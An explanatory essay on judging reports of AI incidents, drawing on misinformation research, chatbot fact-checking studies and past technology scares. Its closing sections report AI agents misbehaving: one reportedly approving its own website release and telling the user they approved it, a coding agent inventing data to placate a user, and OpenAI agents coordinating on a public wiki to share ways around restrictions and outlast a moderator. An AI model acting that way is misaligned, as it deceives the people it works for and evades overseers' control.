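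Results also varied widely. Fendt and colleagues estimated that the effect in a new study of this kind could range from a small harm (−0.33) to a large benefit (1.17). The evidence that lateral reading works better than other methods is also weak, because the difference is significant only at the lenient 10 per cent threshold they chose, not at the usual 5 per cent.

### When searching raises belief in false stories

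In five experiments with American adults, people who searched online to evaluate a false or misleading article became more likely to believe it (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, *Nature*, 2023). Nieman Lab contrasted this result with the advice, often given by media literacy teachers, to open new tabs and look for confirmation or debunking.

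In most of the experiments, participants saw popular articles within two or three days of publication, before most fact-checks come out. Aslett and colleagues therefore paid professional fact-checkers, usually five or six per article, to rate the articles, and treated the most common verdict as the right answer. Participants could call an article true, call it false or misleading, or say they couldn't tell. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of "true" ratings.

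| Experiment | Who was compared | False or misleading articles | True articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. New articles | Searchers and non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles | The same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Same articles as in 2, months later | The same people before and after searching | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. New articles on COVID-19 | The same people before and after searching | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
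| 5. New articles, with searches recorded | Searchers and non-searchers | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In experiment 1, people who searched were 19 per cent more likely to believe a false article than people who did not. In experiment 2, 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly rated an article false switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed an article switched to "false".

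Aslett and colleagues think low-quality search results are to blame. Some topics fall into what researchers call a data void, where little reliable material exists and a search mostly turns up unreliable pages that agree with each other. In experiment 5, a browser plug-in recorded the first ten Google results that people saw. About 38 per cent of people checking a false article got at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15 per cent of those checking a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people for whom at least a tenth of the results were unreliable, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites.

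The words people typed strongly affected whether their searches returned unreliable sites. Searches that used a false article's own headline or web address returned an unreliable site 77 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 rules. Of the searches for "famine" that included "engineered", 63 per cent returned an unreliable site, while none of those without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so searching for it led people to sites that supported the article.

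The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers did not randomly assign good or bad search results, and people with poorer digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline, so the people who saw bad results may have differed in other ways. In experiment 5, 62 per cent of the people told to search dropped out, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The fact-checkers also disagreed fairly often, and searching did less harm on the articles they most agreed were false.

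If the mechanism is right, searching should mislead people most in the first hours of an AI story. A single post may be the only account then, and early articles will repeat its wording. A reader who pastes "AI agent deletes company's records on its own" into a search engine will mostly find copies of the claim, which look like independent confirmation but add no evidence. The company's reply, the host's records and any outside analysis come later.

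The experiments give little support to the prediction that waiting helps. Aslett and colleagues used the same 33 false articles in experiments 2 and 3, and the effect was almost as large three to five months after publication as in the first 48 hours. One likely reason is that most false stories never get a fact-check, so waiting brings nothing new. Waiting helps only if someone with access to the evidence publishes it in the meantime, which may be more common for incidents at named companies. In the PocketOS case, Railway's confirmation and the news that it had recovered the data both appeared within days.

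### How both sets of findings can be right

Wineburg and colleagues taught students to ask who was behind a website, while Aslett and colleagues asked people to find evidence about an article's central claim. They told participants to use the best evidence they could find but, if they found nothing from a source they trusted, to look for relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". That comes close to sending people into a data void. But these instructions can't fully explain the effects, because Aslett and colleagues found similar ones when they shortened the instructions.

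The two kinds of search were also tested on different material. The bullying and minimum wage sites belonged to organisations that the press had covered for years, so searching for their names turned up independent accounts. There may be no such accounts yet for a claim published yesterday. The students also had six hours of teaching, while Aslett's participants had a page of instructions. Aslett and colleagues note that full courses teach more than "search for it", and call for more tests of lateral reading.

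In the 2026 paper *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, researchers in Germany compared the two strategies in a nationally representative trial of 2,666 adults. Some participants learned to check the source and others learned to search for the claim. Both groups became slightly better at telling credible from false material, although some of the improvements were too small to distinguish from zero. Neither strategy backfired. Two weeks later, the trained groups were no longer measurably ahead of the control group, which had also improved.

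Searching can also help, as its advocates expect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of a misleading video, searched the internet and rated it again. Their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already found the videos doubtful before searching, and plenty of reliable material about the pandemic was available.

Whether a search helps seems to depend on what information is available and how a person looks for it. For an AI incident, it would make sense to search for the names of the companies involved plus a plain word such as "outage", and to leave out the headline's most striking phrase. Reading the full story also helps. In *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, people judged news more accurately when they had the whole article instead of only the headline and opening, and when they knew the source.

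Lateral reading can show that a news outlet is respectable, but a respectable outlet may have relied entirely on one founder's account, as early reports on PocketOS did. The Canadian lessons that Brodsky and colleagues tested added the step of tracing information back to its original context, which could help here. A reader who does this may find that ten articles on an incident all link to the same post.

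### Training and belief in true reports

People who reject every story will avoid hoaxes but also miss every real incident, and media literacy tests can hide this problem. Wineburg and colleagues published a test outline with their school trial, and it shows that most tasks presented something that deserved doubt, such as an anonymous photograph or a climate website funded by fossil fuel companies. Students could have gained marks on these tasks just by becoming more suspicious of everything. However, two tasks asked students to pick the more trustworthy of two items, and one lesson used the plain-looking website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which students were meant to discover was a respected charity.

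The effect of training seems to depend on what it teaches people to look at. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* describes an online experiment with 1,336 people that compared several kinds of short training. People who learned to look for warning signs in the content itself, such as unusual formatting, became more sceptical of both false and true news. People who learned to consult outside sources believed less of the false news and more of the true news. General warnings about misinformation helped people less in telling the two apart.

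This is a reason to be careful with lists of warning signs for reports of AI incidents. A true report can have a strange plot, an anonymous author and a badly formatted screenshot. Someone trained to distrust those features would reject some real incidents for reasons unrelated to whether they happened.

The German trial supports the same conclusion. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports that lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources and that searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones. Searching might therefore be more useful to a reader worried about missing real incidents, and lateral reading to one worried about hoaxes.

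In Aslett's experiments, searching mostly made people more willing to believe whatever they were checking. Whether that does good or harm depends on what share of the claims are true. Suppose readers check 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true, and searching has the effects measured in experiment 1. They will accept about 14 more true claims and about 46 more false ones than they would without searching. If 800 of the claims are true, they will accept about 58 more true claims and 11 more false ones. Nobody knows what share of AI incident reports are true.

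The gain was largest for true stories from low-quality sources. In experiment 5, searching made people 23 percentage points more likely to believe these stories, compared with 9 points for true stories from mainstream sources. Some real AI incidents are first reported on a personal blog or in a social media post, and readers who judge these reports only by their source will tend to dismiss them. Searching may turn up evidence that supports them.

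### Asking a chatbot

Many people now put these questions to a chatbot. Surveys cited in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that 7 per cent of news consumers worldwide, and 15 per cent of those under 25, use one for news every week. About half of American adults who get news this way say they have come across information they think is wrong, and about a third find it hard to tell what is true.

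An early experiment shows that a chatbot can be good at catching false stories but poor at recognising true ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses data from a study of 2,159 American participants that DeVerna and colleagues published in 2024. The researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 check 40 political headlines, half of them true. It correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines but confirmed only about 15 per cent of the true ones. It called 20 per cent of the true headlines false and was unsure about another 65 per cent.

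ChatGPT 3.5 answered "unsure" for 65 per cent of true headlines and at most 10 per cent of false ones, so that answer was a sign that a headline was true. A reader who took "unsure" to mean "false" would have rejected most of the true headlines. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and its error rates are a poor guide to current systems. But a better model won't necessarily stop readers from taking "I can't confirm this" to mean "this is false", even though "unverifiable" may be the correct answer on the day of a real AI incident.

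Newer chatbots can search the web and argue with the user. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a month-long study in which participants rated real and AI-generated news items, each a headline with an image. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o then tried to correct their mistakes in conversations of up to nine rounds per item. The conversations reduced participants' belief in misinformation but didn't give them a lasting ability to spot it unaided. The method also relied on the system correctly identifying participants' mistakes, which can't be guaranteed for breaking news.

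A chatbot's citations need the same checks as any other set of sources. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes chatbots built to either match or oppose the user's politics. Each gave a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and cited at least three sources from a media group the researchers had set for it. Three links in an answer can look like independent confirmation when one setting determined all of them. A chatbot that searches the web in the first hours of a story will also find only early copies of it.

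Accuracy tests can miss errors in the reporting they are based on. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from two weeks of BBC reporting across six regional services in February 2026. This measures whether a chatbot can retrieve what the BBC reported, so if a report on an AI incident were mistaken, a chatbot could repeat the mistake and still get full marks.

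AI incidents also raise a problem that political headlines don't, because a reader may well ask a chatbot about an incident involving the company that made it. These experiments weren't designed to test whether that affects the answer, so it would be sensible to ask a rival company's chatbot too and follow the links from both.

### "Rogue", "escaped" and other human-like words

The experiments suggest that wording that makes software sound like a person affects readers less than critics of AI journalism fear. None of them tested "escaped" or "rogue" in a news report, though people have argued over whether "rogue" was a fair word for what happened in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

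*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment, and analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like wording. For example, the human-like version of one passage said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame for AI harms, whether humans could lose control of AI, and similar topics.

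Hou and colleagues compared the results using Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for whole hypotheses. On 12 of 13 measures, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no meaningful difference, and the result on the other measure was inconclusive. A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Afterwards they had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, so a single sitting was long enough to change some opinions. The articles' claims seem to have mattered more than how human the AI sounded.

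The findings leave a gap on AI incidents, because the results for the articles about language models alone were inconclusive on whether the AI itself is responsible for harm and whether humans might lose control. Hou and colleagues also point out that effects could build up over months of reading, which a single-session experiment can't detect.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, used a scenario closer to an incident report. They gave 122 students an invented story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose dangerous home cure put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the company had created a tool that generated the recommendation. Students rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients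 were.

The wording barely changed the average ratings of the AI's responsibility, which were 50 when the story described the AI as acting and 49 when it described the AI as a tool. Petersen and Almor found an effect only with a statistical model that accounted for experience with AI. In that model, students with little experience blamed the AI more when the story described it as acting. This wording also appeared to reduce blame on the company in the model, although the company's raw average was slightly higher in that version (72 against 69). Because the study had only 122 students and its results depend on the choice of model, these effects need testing in a larger study before they can be relied on.

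*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* found a clearer effect in a different setting. People gave an AI more responsibility for an artwork when the description presented the AI as an artist rather than a tool. That description altered the AI's whole role in the story, which is a much bigger change than swapping a few verbs.

"The model escaped its sandbox" sounds more dramatic than "the model reached an outside system", and it also suggests that nobody had told the model to try. If researchers had asked it to find a way out, the headline omits the most important fact about the test, and a version with a calmer verb would omit it too. When a report uses the word "escaped", it helps to check what instructions the model received.

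## Technology scares that were overstated and warnings that were wrongly dismissed

Leaving a model's instructions out of a story is one way to turn a test into a scare. Earlier technology stories, several of which had nothing to do with AI, went wrong in similar ways. Four mistakes recur:

- telling a hypothetical as an event
- naming a culprit before anyone has examined the records
- describing a test as if it had happened in ordinary use
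- treating a manufacturer's denial as the end of the matter

### Hypotheticals told as events

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test to a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. In his account, an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human had the final say on each strike, and the drone killed the operator when the operator refused permission. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton added that once the drone was trained not to do this, it destroyed the operator's communication tower instead. The society called this "one simulated test" in its summary of the event, which Willison (2023) quoted on 1 June, and The Irish Times (2023) carried the story the next day.

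The correction also came on 2 June. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the society's explanation, added to its website, that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton said that the Air Force had never run the experiment but, as Gizmodo Australia reported, still called the outcome plausible.

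The Air Force said people had taken Hamilton's remarks out of context, according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*. That is hard to accept, because The Irish Times quoted him telling the story in the past tense: "So what did it do? It killed the operator." The error began with Hamilton himself, and Goldman's criteria would have given little protection against it, since he had the right job and every apparent opportunity to know. Even if the simulation had taken place, the result would have been a test finding, and nobody would have died.

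The toothbrush story took longer to debunk. On 30 January 2024 the Swiss newspaper Aargauer Zeitung reported that criminals had infected three million electric toothbrushes with malicious software and used them to knock a Swiss company's website offline for four hours, costing millions of dollars. SecurityWeek pointed out that the article said this "actually happened". ITPro's *That electric toothbrush DDoS story you saw* identified the apparent source as the director of systems engineering at the security company Fortinet. A week later Tom's Hardware published the story in English. Cluley's *Tooth be told* reports that hundreds of outlets repeated it.

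404 Media's *The Viral Smart Toothbrush Botnet Story Is Not Real* traced the English version to the Swiss article and concluded that there had been no attack. Fortinet then said that its employee had mentioned toothbrushes only as an illustration, and blamed translation for the confusion. TechRadar reported that the Swiss journalist disputed this, saying Fortinet had supplied the length of the outage and the scale of the damage, withheld the victim's name, and raised no objection when it saw the text before publication. Tom's Hardware added this dispute to its story, *Security firm now says toothbrush DDOS attack didn't happen* (2024), on 9 February.

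The journalist's reply is a reason to doubt Fortinet's account of the interview, but it isn't evidence that the attack happened, because every detail about the attack came from Fortinet.

### Blaming Russia before reading the logs

In November 2011 a water pump failed at a small utility near Springfield, Illinois. A computer repairman checked the control system's logs and found a connection made five months earlier from a Russian internet address. The utility reported this to the Environmental Protection Agency as a precaution, and the report reached a state intelligence centre. On 10 November the centre distributed a memo titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", which attributed the pump's failure to an intruder in Russia. A security consultant received a copy, blogged about it and gave details to reporters. Dozens of news stories followed, and many described the case as the first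 time a hacker had destroyed part of America's infrastructure.

ICS-CERT, the federal team responsible for the security of industrial control systems, heard about the memo on 16 November and sent investigators to the site. A week later, it announced in its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion and no malicious traffic from Russia. It said the memo was based on "raw, unconfirmed data".

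Zetter (2011), in *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*, identified the visitor from Russia as Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He had been on a family holiday there in June when the utility phoned to ask for help with some data. His username appeared in the log beside the Russian address, but the memo's writers assumed that somebody had stolen his password. Mimlitz told Zetter that he "could have straightened it up with just one phone call."

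The memo also cited months of "glitches" in the remote access system as signs of an intruder, but Mimlitz blamed an old computer and another contractor's changes to the network. Once investigators suspected an attack, they took ordinary faults as further evidence of one.

Investigators were able to refute the memo because the utility had kept good logs. A senior official told The Christian Science Monitor (*Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs?*) that many such sites keep poor logs, but that these were detailed enough to rule out an intrusion. With worse logs, investigators might never have been able to confirm or refute the memo.

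On 30 December 2016, The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed federal officials, that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. Within hours, the state's governor, a senator and a congressman had issued outraged statements, according to Seven Days (2017).

That night the Burlington Electric Department identified itself as the utility and confirmed that it had detected malware linked to the Russian operation, but only on one laptop with no connection to the grid. According to Snopes, the Post took almost an hour after this statement to change its headline. On Saturday it added an editor's note withdrawing the claim about the grid.

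The link to Russia also came into doubt on Monday. *What the Washington Post's Hacked Electrical Grid Report Got Wrong* (Hackett, 2017) explains that an alert had gone off when an employee opened a Yahoo email account. The laptop had connected to an internet address on a list that the government had just circulated to utilities. Many addresses on the list belonged to ordinary relay services that many kinds of people use to hide their location. Investigators found malicious software on the laptop, but it was a common criminal package, probably unrelated to the Russian campaign. Officials now thought the traffic might be harmless, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*.

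The utility's first statement shows that an honest admission can still be wrong. Like Railway's statement in the PocketOS case, it went against the speaker's own interest. But the utility and the federal officials were both relying on the government's list, so they were not independent sources on who was responsible, and the utility repeated the list's mistake.

The Post and its critics also disagreed about whether it had contacted the utility before publishing. The Post said it had tried, but an archived copy of the first version, which Connecticut Public (2017) examined, mentions no attempt and calls it "unclear which utility reported the incident". Other outlets that had picked up the story were slower to correct it. MPR News did not update *U.S. officials say Russia hacked a Vermont utility* (2016) until 5 January, three days after the Post's second story.

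### A research test told as a runaway product

In the summer of 2017, Facebook researchers were training chatbots to negotiate with each other. The chatbots drifted from English into repetitive strings of words such as "You I everything else". IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* explained that this happened because the training offered no reward for keeping to English. The researchers wanted chatbots that could eventually deal with people, so they changed the set-up to require English.

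Many outlets reported this as an emergency. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* said that "things got out of hand", and The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected headlines saying that engineers had panicked and shut the system down. IBTimes UK quoted Kevin Warwick, a robotics professor, who warned about military bots and said that anyone who thought this wasn't dangerous had "got their head in the sand". Warwick's credentials were relevant to the general risk, but they weren't evidence that anyone at Facebook had lost control of anything.

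On 31 July Dhruv Batra, one of the project's researchers, criticised the coverage in a post on Facebook. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) explains that the researchers had reprogrammed the chatbots, that bots had invented their own shorthand before, and that the public had never used this system. Facebook issued no statement. The chatbots had indeed stopped using recognisable English, but the reports overstated the AI's independence and the severity of what happened.

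### When the maker was wrong or lying

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Some of the patients died.

After the first accident with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist called the manufacturer, AECL, to ask whether the machine could deliver an overdose. Three days later the company answered that it could not, according to Computing Cases. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had apparently left out the software, so its answer rested on a seriously incomplete understanding of what the machine could do.

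A second overdose occurred in Hamilton, Ontario, in July. *Major event time line*, a chronology of the accidents, records that AECL blamed a faulty switch, modified it, and told users in September that the machine was now safer. In November, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for more hardware safeguards and software changes. The machine overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington, in December and two more in Tyler, Texas, the next spring. Hackaday (2015) reports that the second Tyler patient saw a bright light, heard a sound like frying eggs, felt as if their face was on fire, and died three weeks later.

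The hospital physicist and the machine's operator in Tyler then reproduced the fault, so "impossible" was no longer a defensible answer. After a sixth overdose, and under pressure from the US Food and Drug Administration and a group of users, AECL announced in February 1987 that it would add a hardware circuit to cut off the beam, according to Leveson and Turner. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the company developed and tested the software is still incomplete.

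AECL may have believed what it told the hospital, but Volkswagen knew it was misleading regulators. It fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The regulator's own checks had found no problem. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

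Outsiders discovered Volkswagen's cheating by measuring cars' emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in 2013. It hoped to show European lawmakers that diesels could run cleanly, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the university's researchers. Instead, one Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit and another's were 5 to 20 times the limit, WVU Today (2015) reported. The sponsor had hoped for the opposite result, so bias was an unlikely explanation.

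The ICCT says it published the results in 2014, informed regulators and alerted Volkswagen. The company notified regulators of a voluntary recall that December, but its engineers did not admit to the software until 3 September 2015. The public learned of it two weeks later.

The journalists who wrote the Facebook stories treated odd behaviour in a laboratory as an event in the wider world. In the Volkswagen case, regulators made the opposite mistake by accepting good behaviour in a laboratory as proof of good behaviour on the road.

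### What readers could have noticed

| Case | Time to correction | Clue available to readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Force drone | About a day after the story spread | The summary described a simulation, with no date or place |
| Toothbrushes | Within ten days | The only source was a security company, and nobody named the victim |
| Illinois pump | 13 days from memo to official finding | The story rested on one leaked memo |
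| Vermont grid | One day for the grid, three for the Russian link | The first version didn't identify the utility |
| Facebook chatbots | Days | Some articles included the ordinary reason for the change |
| Therac-25 | 20 months from the first overdose to the announcement of the beam cut-off | A patient sued the maker and the hospital after four months |
| Volkswagen | Almost 16 months from the final report to the admission | Published road tests showed emissions far above the limit |

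In these cases, the false alarms were disproved within two weeks, while the false reassurances lasted more than a year. One reason is that the Illinois utility and Burlington Electric wanted the truth known and had logs to show investigators, while in the other two cases the maker had the most technical information and was either mistaken or hiding something. If a company's denial goes unchallenged for a few weeks, that is therefore weak evidence that the denial was true.

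The clues in the table are weaker than they look in hindsight. ICS-CERT wrote in its bulletin on the Illinois pump that naming the victim of such an incident is "highly unusual". A reader who rejected every story with an unnamed victim would have correctly dismissed the toothbrush story, but would also have dismissed many real intrusions.

The clues work better when a reader applies them to each claim separately. The Illinois story relied on one leaked memo, which was a reason to doubt that a Russian had broken into the system but not that the pump had failed. With the Therac-25, a hospital could be sure that something had injured its patient without knowing how. AECL's denial was a reason to doubt one explanation of the injury, but the injury still needed explaining. A denial deserves more weight when the company says which records it examined and what else could account for the harm. Screenshots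 and transcripts need separate checks because they may be fabricated.

### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned of failures in banking, power and transport, and governments and companies spent years and enormous sums on repairs. Few serious problems occurred when 2000 began. Many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated, but many of the engineers who had done the repairs believed their work had prevented failures.

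The quiet night is only weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet night was 90 per cent likely if the danger was real and the repairs were good, and 99 per cent likely if there had never been much danger. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should lower the chance of a real danger only from 50 to about 48 per cent.

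Better evidence about the Y2K bug comes from the date faults that engineers found in important programs before 2000 and from what happened in the systems they missed. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the year changed and gave some of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The bug was real and could do harm, but this doesn't justify every prediction of collapse or every repair bill.

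Sceptics answer that some countries spent much less and also had few failures. This is reasonable evidence that part of the spending was wasted, but weaker evidence that the bug was harmless, because those countries used a lot of software that others had already repaired, and some depended less on computers.

People can also excuse a false alarm by claiming that they prevented a disaster. After the Vermont story was discredited, the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy noted that some people still considered the episode a success because the government had shared information early enough for utilities to find threats. But if the traffic was harmless, there was no Russian attack to prevent. When someone says that a warning about an AI system averted a disaster, readers can fairly ask what fault they found, whether anyone else saw it, and what happened where nobody fixed it.

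### Orben's cycle of panics

The psychologist Amy Orben argues in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that alarm about new technology follows a pattern. She begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared them to alcoholics. Hardly anyone worries about radio drama now, but researchers and commentators have since asked almost the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media.

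Orben divides the cycle into four stages. First, people link a new technology to a change that already worries them, such as youth violence, and assume that the technology affects everyone in the same way. Second, politicians take up the cause, which wins them attention, and ask scientists for answers. Third, the scientists start almost from scratch because they have no shared theory that carries over from earlier technologies. Fourth, their results arrive too slowly to guide policy, and public attention has already moved to a newer technology.

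During the comic book scare of the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for children's maladjustment, and legislators restricted what comics could contain. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and later critics blamed it on video games and song lyrics.

People who dismiss reports of AI incidents sometimes appeal to this history. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes a cautious version of the argument, suggesting that some present worries about AI may fade as worries about early portable cameras did. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports evidence for one psychological cause of such worries, finding that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. But the paper adds that this finding shouldn't necessarily calm fears about any particular technology, because a truly dangerous one could still appear.

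Orben's account is also easy to misuse. In the cases Orben describes, people's fears faded because they moved on to something newer, not because evidence settled them, so the end of a panic doesn't show that the original worry was false. Orben writes mostly about slow, diffuse effects on children, which are hard to separate from other influences in their lives. By contrast, people can check logs to find out whether an AI agent deleted a database. The cycle can help explain why a story about such an event spreads so fast, but it is little help in judging whether the event happened.

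### Why famous cases give no base rate

The cases above include five overstated stories and two dismissed or hidden dangers. That ratio doesn't show how often such reports are wrong, because writers retell these cases for their drama. The sample also leaves out every concealed incident that nobody has uncovered and every false alarm that people still believe. Estimating the error rate would require checking each report in a fair sample, as in later attempts to measure errors in AI reporting.

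Claims that a warning was a false alarm are hard to check. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases in which critics said that governments had acted against a trivial or nonexistent danger, and accepted only four as false alarms. Irish Environment lists the four as a swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In about 30 other cases, the scientific evidence pointed to a real risk. In the rest, the risk was still uncertain or there were problems with how people had defined it.

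Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen and colleagues used questionable criteria and labelled very uncertain risks as "real" without evidence of harm. If Cox is right, their count of four false alarms among 88 cases is too low. A fairer count would still need a large "unknown" category, since failing to prove that an alarm was false doesn't make it true. All 88 cases had also already been called false alarms by somebody, so even a perfect count would not give the share of all warnings that are mistaken.

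Hansen and Tickner note in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports are the opposite of false alarms, because warnings existed and nobody acted on them. Those reports were meant to collect missed warnings, so they can't provide a base rate either.

The Illinois pump hack was a false alarm, but some later reports of hacked water systems were true. In the summer of 2026, the FBI confirmed attacks on water systems in at least seven states, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026). Officials were more careful this time about naming a culprit. They concluded that hackers working for the Iranian state were "likely" responsible for the attacks in Minnesota but did not name a specific group, according to WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on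 Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026).

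## Screenshots, transcripts and public records as evidence

Good logs settled the Illinois water pump story, but people reading about an AI incident seldom see a log. They usually see a screenshot, and sometimes a link to a chatbot conversation or a web page that anyone can open. How much such a record proves depends on how easily someone could fake it, who controls it, and which of the five claims is in question: the event, the AI's role, its independence, the harm or the wider lesson about AI. The table lists records roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

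| Record | Who controls it | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshot | Whoever posts it | Very little alone, though it can lead to a better record | All five claims |
| Full transcript, supplied as a file | Whoever holds the file | If genuine and complete, what instructions the model received and what it did | The size of the harm; what the case shows about AI in general |
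| Shared chat link | The chatbot's developer, though the user chooses what to share | That this chatbot wrote these words in this conversation | Whether anything happened outside the chat; hidden direction; harm; AI in general |
| Company log | The company | Which account or system acted, and when | Anything the company left out; harm to others; AI in general |
| Third-party server log | The owner of the affected site | That a request arrived from a certain address at a certain time | Whether an AI sent it; who directed it; often the harm; AI in general |
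| Archived public page | A web archive, or a site that keeps old versions | That the text was public by a certain date | Whether an AI wrote it; who directed it; harm; AI in general |

Outsiders would find it hard to fake a company's log, but the company can edit it or release only the parts that suit it. The log is therefore better evidence when it shows the company at fault than when it supports the company's defense.

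The records that are hardest to fake often explain the least about an incident. An archived page can prove that an insulting post was online on a given day, but not whether a person or an agent wrote it. A full transcript could settle that, but whoever holds it can edit it. The two kinds of record are most useful together. For example, a user's transcript might show an agent deleting a database at 2:14 p.m., and the hosting provider's log might show a deletion in the same minute. The user would have needed to know when the deletion happened to fake that transcript, so the match makes forgery less likely but doesn't rule it out.

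### What a genuine transcript can hide

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected screenshots and shared chat links that people had posted online for *Scheming in the wild*. They write that shared links "cannot be doctored or faked". That is a fair description of the chat's text, which is hosted on the developer's website, where the user can't change it. But a link may leave out standing instructions that the user saved elsewhere in the account. The user may also have had many unremarkable conversations before sharing the alarming one.

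Screenshots are much weaker evidence, since anyone can alter one or crop out the instruction that produced the answer. Rejecting them all would still be a mistake, because an honest user may have nothing else to post at first. Many agents run in coding tools instead of chat windows, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that screenshots can capture these sessions. A reader can ask whether the user has released the rest of the session and whether anyone else has seen it.

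Readers may also be unable to tell who wrote a particular line. In one case in the study, Claude reportedly wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then told the user that they had approved it. A reader with a screenshot of that exchange can't tell whether the user typed the message and forgot, or lied about it. The developer's log might show where the message came from.

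Several reports in the study include a confession. One coding agent kept saying that it had fixed a fault, invented data to support this, and later said it had done so to make the user "stop being angry". The invented data is evidence of what the agent did, but the explanation is much weaker evidence of why, because a model questioned afterwards writes a new answer, and an angry user may have suggested it. Headlines about an AI that "admits" something often rely on such answers.

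### The German wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues on 4 September 2026, reported about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSEwiki, a German-language programming wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had used it to share answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions.

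After the Hugging Face intrusion, the researchers looked for traces of other agents. Willison (2026) quotes their account of the search in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. They asked a chatbot, Kimi K3, which kinds of website an agent with restricted web access might still be able to write to. Its answers included early wikis, and they then asked about particular ones. They could therefore find the posts without relying on OpenAI's version of events.

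The wiki's edit history makes it unlikely that these posts were ordinary spam, which people looking for runaway agents might mistake for them. The site keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, so Von Arx and colleagues could rebuild most of the pages a moderator had deleted. The first successful post appeared on 24 May, and for the next three weeks the agents mostly left lists of useful links. On 16 June activity jumped, and they began writing to one another. Spam doesn't usually respond to its surroundings, but on 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

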